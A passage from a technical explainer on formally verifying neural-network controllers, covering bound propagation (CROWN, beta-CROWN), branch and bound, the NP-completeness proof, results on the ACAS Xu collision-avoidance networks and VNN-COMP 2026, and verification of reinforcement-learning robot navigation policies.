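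A linear relaxation keeps more information about such units. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive. On a graph of the ReLU, a straight line from the left end to the right end lies above the function everywhere, and the two enclose a triangle. The relaxation allows q to be anywhere in this triangle:

q ≥ 0, q ≥ z, q ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

In the example, l = −1 and h = 0.4, so q ≤ (2/7)(z + 1). Substituting this into u = x − 3q gives

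u ≥ x − (6/7)(x + d − 0.2) = (x − 6d + 1.2)/7

The right-hand side has a minimum of about −0.31, at x = 0.2 and d = 0.6. This is above −0.5, so the property is proven without examining any cases. The bound is still pessimistic, since the real controller turns right at that point with u = 0.2. A mixed-integer solver would get the same first bound if it replaced M with this unit's own limits, 1 and 0.4.

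For a deep network, a general linear-programming solver can handle all the triangles together, but it is slow. *CROWN*, a method for propagating linear bounds, is much cheaper because it picks one line below and one line above each ReLU and then substitutes backwards. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
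2. To get a lower bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Replace the values entering those units with their formulas in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then take the lowest value over the input region, which for a box is at a corner.

Step 2 needs l and h for every hidden unit. The solver can get them by running the same procedure with each hidden unit as the output. One backward run takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training a network.

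The lower line is q ≥ αz, where any α from 0 to 1 is valid but some values give tighter bounds than others. Suppose the engineers also want to know how hard the example controller can turn right. The upper bound on u is x − 3α(x + d − 1.2), which reaches 3.2 when α = 1 but only 1, the true maximum, when α = 0. The solver can adjust α step by step to tighten the bound and stop at any time, because every α in this range gives a correct bound.

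### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, the solver can divide the problem into parts and compute new bounds for each, which are tighter because the parts are smaller. This method is called branch and bound, and most of the strongest current solvers use it.

One way to get tighter bounds is to split the input region. Interval arithmetic failed on the query with d ≤ 0.6, but it succeeds after two cuts. It gives u ≥ 0.2 for x between 0.2 and 0.6, u ≥ 0 between 0.6 and 0.8, and u ≥ −0.4 between 0.8 and 1. These pieces cover the whole region, and all three bounds are above −0.5. ReluVal works this way, and at each cut it splits the input that most influences the output.

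Li and colleagues compare two rules for choosing which input to cut. The simpler one cuts the longest side of the box, which here is x. The other multiplies each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. For the bound (x − 6d + 1.2)/7, the products are about 0.11 for x and 0.51 for d, so the solver would cut d. If the threshold in the query were −0.25, the linear bound of −0.31 would no longer be enough, but cutting either input at its midpoint would raise it to −0.2. Li and colleagues usually prefer the weighted rule but say it does not always help.

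The other way is to split on a ReLU, with one branch for the active state and one for the inactive state, as in the solution by hand. Each split makes one more unit linear, so enough splits remove every relaxation. But fast bound propagation can still give loose bounds. Suppose the question is whether the command can exceed 1.5, perhaps the limit of the steering gear, in the active branch of the example. The formula there is 3.6 − 2x − 3d, which reaches 3.2 over the whole box, at x = 0.2 and d = 0. The unit is inactive at that point, so the point lies outside this branch. Plain CROWN cannot exclude it because it cannot use the condition x + d ≥ 1.2 that defines the branch, and there are no more ReLUs to split.

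*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β for each split. In the active branch, x + d − 1.2 is never negative, so adding β(x + d − 1.2) to the formula still gives a correct upper bound for any β of zero or more. With β = 3, the sum simplifies to x, which is at most 1, so the command never exceeds 1.5 in this branch. The multiplier also reveals empty branches. If d were limited to 0.1, x + d could never reach 1.2, so no input would make the unit active. The upper bound would then fall without limit as β grew, and the solver could discard the branch.

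Bounds that take less computation let a solver examine many more branches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 image-classification queries with a one-hour limit on each. A solver that used linear programming averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds per query and ran out of time on 36%. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which can work on thousands of branches at once and are hard to use with linear-programming solvers.

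α,β-CROWN, named after the two sets of adjustable numbers, combines these parts. It begins by looking for a counterexample directly. From many starting inputs it moves step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and it returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. On the original steering query, a start in the active part leads to the corner x = 1 and d = 1, which is a violation. A start in the inactive part, where u = x, leads to x = 0.2 and stops there at a harmless right turn. About 60% of the region is inactive, so a single start would often fail. If the whole search fails, α,β-CROWN tries bounds without any splits, and only if these are inconclusive does it begin branch and bound. If the time limit passes first, the answer is "unknown".

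The same procedure handles controllers that score several manoeuvres. To prove that "strong left" never scores highest, α,β-CROWN compares its score with all the others together. It finishes checking a part of the region once the bounds show that one other manoeuvre scores higher than "strong left" throughout that part. Splitting the region helps because "weak left" may score higher throughout one part and "straight on" may do so in the next.

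### Why some queries stay hard

Katz and colleagues prove that answering such queries is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Their proof shows that a fast solver for networks could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, a logic problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

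To turn this into a network, let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not-b" is 1 − b. Each clause becomes one ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

If at least one of the three parts is true, their sum is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses. An input that makes the total equal to n is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a solver that answers the network query has also solved that problem.

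The construction must also exclude network inputs between 0 and 1. The quantity x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between, so requiring it to be at most zero leaves only 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues' appendix instead requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this fails to exclude x = 0.5, where both terms are zero. Using x − ReLU(2x − 1) instead repairs the argument and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

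One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of networks built from 3-SAT problems. The answers to its 100 instances, half satisfiable and half not, are known in advance, so a wrong answer shows that the solver is faulty.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers settle many practical queries quickly, but some are still hard. Ladner and colleagues include results for α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (about 5%) timed out.

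### What each method promises

A sound verifier never declares a false property proven, and a complete one always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. The methods differ in both respects, even before rounding errors come into play:

| Method | Is an UNSAT answer reliable? | Does it always reach an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| SMT with an "or" for each ReLU | Yes | Yes, after at most 2ⁿ cases |
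| Reluplex | Yes | Yes, because it splits when repairs go on too long |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes, if M is large enough | Yes |
| Interval or linear bounds alone | Yes | No |
| Bounds with input splitting | Yes | Only if the worst output is not exactly at the threshold |
| Bounds with ReLU splitting | Yes | Yes with β-CROWN, no with plain CROWN |

Wang, Pei and colleagues prove that input splitting can narrow the output range to any desired precision in a finite number of steps. This settles every query where there is a gap between the output's true extreme and the threshold. If d can go up to 0.7 in the example, there is no gap for the query of whether u can fall strictly below −0.5, because the minimum of u is exactly −0.5, at x = 1 and d = 0.7. Interval arithmetic puts the lower bound slightly under −0.5 in every box around that corner, however small, so input splitting never ends.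 Splitting on the ReLU instead settles the query in one step.

An incomplete method can still be useful. *SuperSimple*, an entry in VNN-COMP 2026 from RWTH Aachen University, looks for a counterexample, tries to prove there is none using linear bounds without splitting, and reports "unknown" if neither settles the query. Its developer wrote it to show how many of the competition's queries simple techniques can solve.

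Unsoundness is more serious. *SobolBox*, another entry, samples the network at many points, searches for the extreme outputs and reports UNSAT if none of the outputs it finds is a violation. Its developer says these answers are high-confidence but not sound. The controller in the first section turned the wrong way only in a narrow band around 44°, so such a method could miss the band and report that the controller is safe.

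### Few inputs, many inputs and smooth units

The hard networks in the 3-SAT proof need one input for every logical variable. Controllers that take only a few measurements as input are easier to verify. With two inputs, a single layer of 300 ReLUs divides the input plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations of those ReLUs are impossible.

Having few inputs also makes input splitting practical. Halving every side of the region produces 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 512 for the nine inputs of the small robot. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving every side would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting on the ReLUs is usually more practical for image networks, particularly in local robustness queries, where the region is so small that many units stay in one state. The solver *PyRAT*, for example,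 splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks.

Some controllers use smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Splitting a unit into "active" and "inactive" cases doesn't make these functions linear, so neither Reluplex's repair rule nor the δ formula applies directly. Bound propagation does apply, because it needs only a straight line below the curve and another above it. Li and colleagues show how to choose these lines for the sine function. Where the curve bends downwards, a line joining its two ends stays below it and a tangent stays above. Where it bends upwards, the reverse is true. Where the range includes both kinds of bend, two tangents can work.

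The same approach works for tanh. Between 0 and 1, the joining line and the tangent at the midpoint are at most about 0.09 apart. Cutting this range in half shrinks the largest gap to about 0.02 in each half. More cuts bring the lines as close to the curve as the solver needs, but they never coincide with it. A proof for a smooth network therefore needs some margin between the worst output and the threshold. α,β-CROWN also has such lines for products, divisions and trigonometric functions, which appear in a vehicle's equations of motion, so the solver can bound a network and the movement it causes together.

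## Results on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The prototype networks for ACAS Xu are the field's standard test case. Researchers have run solvers on the same ten properties of these networks since 2017, so the results show both how the networks behave and how much the solvers have improved.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated in advance a score for how good each turn advisory is in each encounter with another aircraft (the intruder), and stored the scores in a lookup table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the table has 120 million grid points with five scores each. At four bytes per score, it would take up 2.4 GB, which is consistent with Katz and colleagues' figure of over 2 GB. Certified aircraft hardware may not have that much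 memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

Seven quantities describe a situation. Two of them determine which of 45 networks to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. The other five are the inputs to each network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Angles are positive to the left, the opposite of the convention in the toy controllers above.

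Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and scores five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary, a weak left or right is a turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right is a turn at 3° per second, or a full circle in two minutes. A network of this shape has 13,305 weights and biases, so all 45 together contain about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as the table.

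Replacing the table with a network saves memory but makes verification harder. Between grid points, the table uses the scores of the nearest point, so an engineer could check its advisories for every situation by going through its 120 million entries. The network's scores vary continuously between those points, so checking a finite list of points can't cover every situation. Katz and colleagues mention that this continuity sometimes makes the network better than the table.

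The 45 networks are research prototypes, so a fault in one of them is not evidence of a fault in equipment that aircraft carry. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, as a system under development that uses lookup tables and is meant to replace TCAS II, the current system for preventing mid-air collisions. Wang and colleagues, who built ReluVal, write instead that ACAS Xu uses neural networks and is due to be installed in more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, so that number can hardly refer to it, and two other accounts, including that of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, contradict the claim that it uses neural networks.

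### Ten properties and their first verdicts

Katz and colleagues checked the following properties with Reluplex. The times are totals over all the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 |
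| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | UNSAT | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | "Clear of conflict" | UNSAT | 50 |
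| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | SAT | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, ahead and to the right, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | UNSAT | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to the left and not ahead | "Clear of conflict" | UNSAT | 5.5 |

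Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network. The others concern most or all of the 45.

The settled cases took about ten days of computing time, but this was still a large advance over existing solvers. Katz and colleagues also gave those solvers eight simpler queries on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. It also avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. Property 1 was the hardest, with about 1.5 million splits over all the networks, and the search stayed far short of 300 splits deep.

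Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen input points of one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input value altered the advisory. At the other two, Reluplex found a change of 0.05 or less that did. Checking larger changes took far longer. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

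How much a proof shows depends on the exact limits of the property. Property 3 concerns the network's reaction to a head-on threat, but its formal version covers only cases where the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change the aircraft's heading by less than 3° in that time, so hardly any advisory could help. The proof rules out an absurd output, but it does not show that the network would have warned the aircraft in time.

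Property 4 is narrower still because it fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, so the proof does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a hundredth of a degree.

### The timeout and the violations

Property 7 comes closest to testing for needless sharp turns. It concerns the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds. With that much time left, the network should never advise a strong turn. The query covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Reluplex ran out of time, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input region and the particular network.

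Property 8 concerns a network used when vertical separation will be lost in 100 seconds and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. If the intruder is behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction, the network should either continue the weak left turn or return to "clear of conflict". The solver Reluplex found an input for which the network does neither and its advice differs from the lookup table's. Katz and colleagues treated this as a real fault to be corrected by retraining. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy.

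Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. The researchers accepted these violations because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. All 36 networks are used when that advisory was a turn, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is distant.

This explanation is reasonable, since an aircraft whose advisories changed every second would be hard to fly and hard for other pilots to predict. But it means that the written property left out the designers' preference for steady advisories, even though the previous advisory is one of the seven quantities that define the situation.

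"Far away" can also be misleading. The property requires the intruder to be at least 55,948 feet away, but in any direction. The aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, so it can reach an intruder straight ahead at that minimum distance in about 49 seconds. Continuing a turn may then be sensible for reasons unrelated to the previous advisory.

The explanation also doesn't seem to cover every violation. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers checked property 2 on all 45 networks, including the nine for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". If Ladner and colleagues' list of results follows the order of the networks, as it appears to, the property fails on five of those nine. A tendency to repeat "clear of conflict" cannot explain why a network ranks it last.

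Engineers who accept a violation should therefore write the exception into the property and run the solver again. Property 8 has a suitable form: the network may continue the previous turn or return to "clear of conflict", but it may not begin a different turn. A version of property 2 in this form would distinguish harmlessly continuing the previous turn from starting an unexplained new one, but the ten properties do not include it. Without it, the 35 SAT answers show only that the original requirement was wrong or incomplete, and the networks could still have a real fault in the same region.

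### How later solvers settled the open cases

Reluplex left five cases unresolved: property 7, and property 1 on four networks. Wang and colleagues' ReluVal resolved all five. It finished property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days on the same machine without finishing. ReluVal finished property 7 in 2 hours 34 minutes.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but the speed-up varied widely between properties. On property 6, ReluVal took 47 seconds and Reluplex took 61 hours. On property 2, the two solvers took about 33 and 34 hours. ReluVal's speed depends on how soon its bounds become tight enough in each piece of the input region.

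Results from ReluVal also cast doubt on Reluplex's earlier counterexamples to property 2 on two networks. Wang and colleagues concluded that these came from rounding errors in Reluplex's ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

The results table in the ReluVal paper lists running times without verdicts, so it does not show whether property 7 holds. The paper states that ReluVal gives formal guarantees for all the properties tested, but this cannot mean that every property holds, since property 8 is false.

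The totals from VNN-COMP 2026 suggest that property 7 is false as well. The three leading solvers each found 47 violations in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Property 8 accounts for one, and property 2 for at most 40: the 35 that Katz and colleagues reported and five on the additional networks. The remaining violations, at least six, must be among the seven cases that no earlier proof covers: property 7, and properties 3 and 4 on each of three networks that Katz and colleagues left out.

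If all 35 original violations are real, six of those seven cases must be violations, and property 7 could be the exception. If one of the two disputed counterexamples was a rounding error, all seven must be violations. They cannot both be rounding errors, because the total would then be at most 46, which is too low. This argument assumes that Reluplex's UNSAT answers were correct and that the published list is in order, so it is weaker evidence than a counterexample that anyone can run.

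### The same networks at VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 benchmark consists of 186 instances, each with a network, a query and a time limit of 116 seconds. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each.

The table below gives the results on these instances and the overall scores in the main track. A solver could earn up to 100 points on each of that track's 24 benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400. The penalties are for wrong answers and for missing or invalid counterexamples.

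| Solver | ACAS Xu: UNSAT | ACAS Xu: SAT | ACAS Xu: penalties | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 665.3 |
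| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | 0 |

Three solvers settled everything, so each answered property 7 within 116 seconds. On property 1, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network, or a little over a minute for all 45, excluding startup time. Vibecheck took 3.3 to 5.4 seconds per network. Some of the improvement over ReluVal's four hours comes from hardware, since the 2026 solvers could use a graphics processor and ReluVal ran on CPU cores. Solvers can be faster still when a violation exists, and α,β-CROWN found each of its first six counterexamples to property 2 in less than half a second.

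Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second overall and received no penalties in the main track.

Three solvers achieved perfect results on the ACAS Xu benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes the best solvers. All three received the full 100 points because the competition awards none for speed. The benchmark is also a poor guide to performance on other problems. For example, nnenum solved 183 of the 186 instances but came eleventh overall. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, whereas the largest image classifier in the competition has about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters. Solver developers have also had nine years to tune their programs on the ACAS Xu networks.

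The benchmark still has some uses. SuperSimple, which never splits a query, solved only 92 instances, so about half the instances require more than a search for counterexamples and one round of bounds. The benchmark also exposes programming errors. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result in the competition partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

The benchmark does not measure whether the networks are safe, and a SAT answer is not necessarily a fault. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of properties 3 and 4. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. Repeating that advisory may be correct even with an intruder straight ahead, since the two aircraft are at different heights. The competition applies the properties to these networks anyway.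 Each of the ten properties also concerns only a single decision, whereas closed-loop studies such as the one by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues examine whether the aircraft stay apart.

Researchers have begun building harder problems from the same networks. Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. The competition included 120 instances based on this method, some derived from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

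Two further sets of 50 queries each use the new features of VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the queries, but the sets' names indicate their general form. The "isomorphic" set presumably tests whether the outputs of two networks with the same structure can differ by more than some limit. The strongest solvers still differ in how many of these queries they can settle. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 (46 UNSAT and 4 SAT), PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

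The "monotonic" set presumably tests whether an output always moves in the same direction as an input increases. For example, one might expect the case for "clear of conflict" to get stronger as the intruder gets further away. All 50 answers were SAT, so the set measures only how well solvers find counterexamples. Four solvers found all 50, and CORA found 47. Whether the violations matter depends on whether the networks ought to be monotonic in those inputs, which the counts do not show.

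### Proof compared with sampling

Suppose that engineers ran the networks through 1.5 million simulated encounters, as they did with the earlier ACAS Xu logic, and saw no failure. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of encounters, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 1.5 million and p = 2 in a million, this is about 5%. The engineers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than about 2 encounters in a million, but not that it never occurs. A fault that affects one encounter in ten million would have an 86% chance of going undetected in all the tests. To lower the limit to one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

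The limit also applies only to the distribution the engineers draw their tests from. The close, fast, head-on situations in property 3 make up about one part in 40 million of the input range in property 7, so 1.5 million samples drawn uniformly from that range would have a 96% chance of including none of them. A sensible test programme would simulate dangerous encounters more often, but the limit of 2 in a million would then apply only to the chosen mixture of encounters. If real traffic differs from that mixture, the true rate can be higher.

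A search guided by its earlier results does better than random sampling but can also miss violations. Wang and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which adjusts a starting input step by step towards a violation, on 40 ACAS Xu properties they knew to be false. With 10 starting inputs, the attack found violations of 6 properties; with 50, it found violations of 24. ReluVal found violations of all 40.

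SobolBox bases its UNSAT answers on failing to find a counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists. On ACAS Xu, it gave 115 UNSAT answers and found 42 of the 47 violations. It received no penalties, so it must have left the other five violated properties unanswered instead of declaring them true. An engineer who saw only these results might conclude that its UNSAT answers are as reliable as proofs.

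SobolBox's good record on the ACAS Xu networks did not carry over to another benchmark in the same competition. The networks in that benchmark also have five inputs, but they generate camera images of a vehicle ahead and estimate the distance to it. SobolBox answered all 21 queries and got two wrong, and nothing in the answers themselves distinguished those two from the rest. The totals suggest that it answered UNSAT where other solvers had valid counterexamples.

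SobolBox, which uses sampling, took about 66 seconds for each network on property 1, far longer than PyRAT took to prove the same result. PyRAT's speed advantage depends on the networks having few inputs, and for very large networks sampling may be the only method that finishes.

A solver can also measure the extent of a fault, which a single counterexample does not reveal. Wang and colleagues fixed four of one network's five inputs and varied only the distance, from 400 to 10,000 feet. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at every distance in that range. Their solver, ReluVal, divided the range into about 262,000 pieces and proved that the advice is correct up to about 6,402 feet. It found violations from there to 10,000 feet. An engineer could use these results to decide where the network needs retraining or where another system should take over.

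Proofs also have limited coverage. For 40 of the 45 networks, only properties 1 to 4 apply, and their regions together make up about 0.02% of the input range in property 7. Simulated encounters are spread much more widely, and each one includes a sequence of advisories and the movement of both aircraft. A set of simulations without failures can therefore provide some evidence about situations that no property covers.

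## Results on ground robots and camera-based steering

Engineers can check a suspicious output from the ACAS Xu networks against the lookup table those networks imitate, but they have no such table for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Amir and colleagues trained 780 networks for the same small robot, all of which succeeded in training. They then used a solver to find which networks could make the robot drive into an obstacle or turn on the spot forever.

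### Six queries for a robot without a map

The robot is a TurtleBot 3, about 14 by 18 cm. At each step, its network either moves it 5 cm forward or turns it 30° left or right. Turning doesn't change the robot's position, so only a forward step can cause a collision.

Three of the queries concern collisions. One places an obstacle straight ahead, with the central lidar reading between 0.135 and 0.185 metres. Every other reading is at least 0.2 metres, as is the distance to the target, so the robot has room to turn. A violation is any such input for which "forward" scores highest. A robot that makes this choice hits the obstacle within two steps. The other two queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right of straight ahead.

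The remaining three queries concern loops, such as the endless left and right turns mentioned earlier. Suppose the target is 20° to the right. The robot turns right by 30°, which puts the target 10° to the left, and then turns left by 30°, back to its original heading. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the robot repeats the two turns forever.

To find such a loop, the solver needs two copies of the network, one per step, and a rule that links their inputs. Amir and colleagues kept this rule simple by making the angle between neighbouring lidar beams equal to the angle of one turn. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour did, so six of the seven readings carry over and only one is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by a twelfth of a circle. The last two queries use twelve copies of the network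 to look for a full circle of left turns or of right turns.

As printed, the rule for the angle adds or subtracts 1/12 and requires the result to stay between 0 and 1, without letting it wrap around. The query for alternating turns therefore misses any loop in which the target's direction crosses the point where the angle scale jumps between 1 and 0. The robustness box around x = 0.99, discussed earlier, has a similar problem.

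### What the solver found in 780 policies

Amir and colleagues used three standard training algorithms: DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. Each produced 260 networks, from 52 random seeds with five training stages per seed. They kept only networks with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so the success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another. They gave the solver, Marabou, up to 12 hours for each of the 4,680 queries. It usually settled collision queries in seconds and alternating-loop queries in minutes, but full-circle queries took hours. About 9.6% of all queries timed out, all of them full-circle queries.

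The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 networks violated each property.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle of left turns | 56 | 5 | 26 |
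| Full circle of right turns | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The full-circle counts are minimums because about half of the DDQN queries in those two rows timed out. In all, 752 networks violated a collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO.

A network can succeed in 96% of its runs and still fail a query, because the solver returns SAT if even one bad combination of readings exists. Without a map, the robot can encounter almost any arrangement of obstacles, so engineers can't dismiss such combinations as impossible.

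To choose between the two remaining networks, Amir and colleagues measured what they call bravery by repeating a query with different distances to an obstacle straight ahead. This gave the shortest distance at which each network might still move forward, about 0.42 metres for the first and 0.88 metres for the second. The lidar's range is only one metre, so the second network keeps the robot from approaching almost anything the lidar detects, and the robot may never reach a target near an obstacle. They therefore preferred the first, braver network.

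The proofs for these two networks don't rule out every collision. To compare algorithms whose scores have different ranges, Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if "forward" beat the other actions by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the winning action's lead in 75% of sampled decisions. But the robot moves forward whenever "forward" has the highest score, even if its lead is smaller than the margin. An UNSAT answer therefore rules out only collisions where "forward" wins by the set margin, and nobody has shown that the two networks would pass with a margin of zero. (The safety margin recommended earlier makes the test stricter instead, by counting near-violations as violations.) The SAT answers don't have this problem, because each comes with an input on which the network makes the wrong choice.

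Amir and colleagues also ran flawed policies on the physical robot and saw the predicted collisions and loops, some of which they published on video. They do not report how many trials they ran, so the results show that the faults occur on the physical robot but not how often.

A gradient-guided search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, about two thirds. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the search started from only one point per query, the centre of the input region. More starting points would probably have helped, as they did for Wang and colleagues on ACAS Xu.

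Further training sometimes made a network violate a full-circle property it had previously satisfied. This happened in 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. Engineers who continue training a network after verifying it therefore have to verify it again.

None of the six properties covers a turn away from the target when the way is clear. Checking for such a turn requires only one copy of the network, so the solver could probably do it about as quickly as it answers the collision queries.

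### Bounded commands are not collision-free routes

Another way to use a solver is to calculate how much a robot's command can change when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* for a network that outputs a speed and a turn rate. Its 26 inputs are 20 lidar values, the distance and angle to the goal, the previous commands, and a running budget for time spent near obstacles. They trained it with a method called VIA, which limits the average number of steps the robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle in the worst 10% of runs.

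After training, He and colleagues used a tool called POLAR, which represents the possible values at each layer by a polynomial in the input errors plus an interval that covers the approximation error. With errors of up to 0.01 in the inputs, the range guaranteed to contain the network's commands was on average 0.019 metres per second wide for speed and 0.087 radians (about 5°) per second wide for turn rate. The calculation took 2.5 seconds per state. The approximation errors grow with the size of the network, so the researchers used hidden layers of only 26 units.

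If every turn rate in the range is to the right, no sensor error within the limit can make the robot turn left in that state. This result does not prove that the route is free of collisions.

To check whether the commands could lead to collisions, He and colleagues took nine commands from each range by combining the ends and middle of both outputs. They simulated each command for one control interval, called the state safe if none led to a collision, and reported the share of visited states that passed. This check leaves out the other commands in the range, everything that happens after the interval, and all states that the recorded runs did not visit. He and colleagues say it is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety.

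The results show that a high share guarantees little. In the table, TD3 is a controller trained without safety constraints, and RCPO is one whose training penalises average cost.

| Controller | Runs ending in collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| RCPO, simulation | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, simulation | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
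| VIA, physical robot | 8.0% | – | 99.2% |

He et al. point out that RCPO has the lowest average cost but a lower pass rate than VIA, and conclude that average cost misses some risks. The pass rate also misses risks. TD3 had a higher pass rate than RCPO even though it collided almost four times as often. When they moved VIA from simulation to a Clearpath Jackal robot for 500 trials, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, but its pass rate hardly changed. In the simulated VIA runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states had still passed.

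### Why an image property has no simple formula

When a controller receives the waypoint's bearing as a number, "the waypoint is on the right" can be written as an inequality such as x ≥ 0.2. A camera-based controller instead receives pixels, 12,544 of them for a grey image of 112 by 112, and no single pixel gives the bearing. Each pixel's brightness depends on the weather, the road surface and the shadows as well as on where the road goes.

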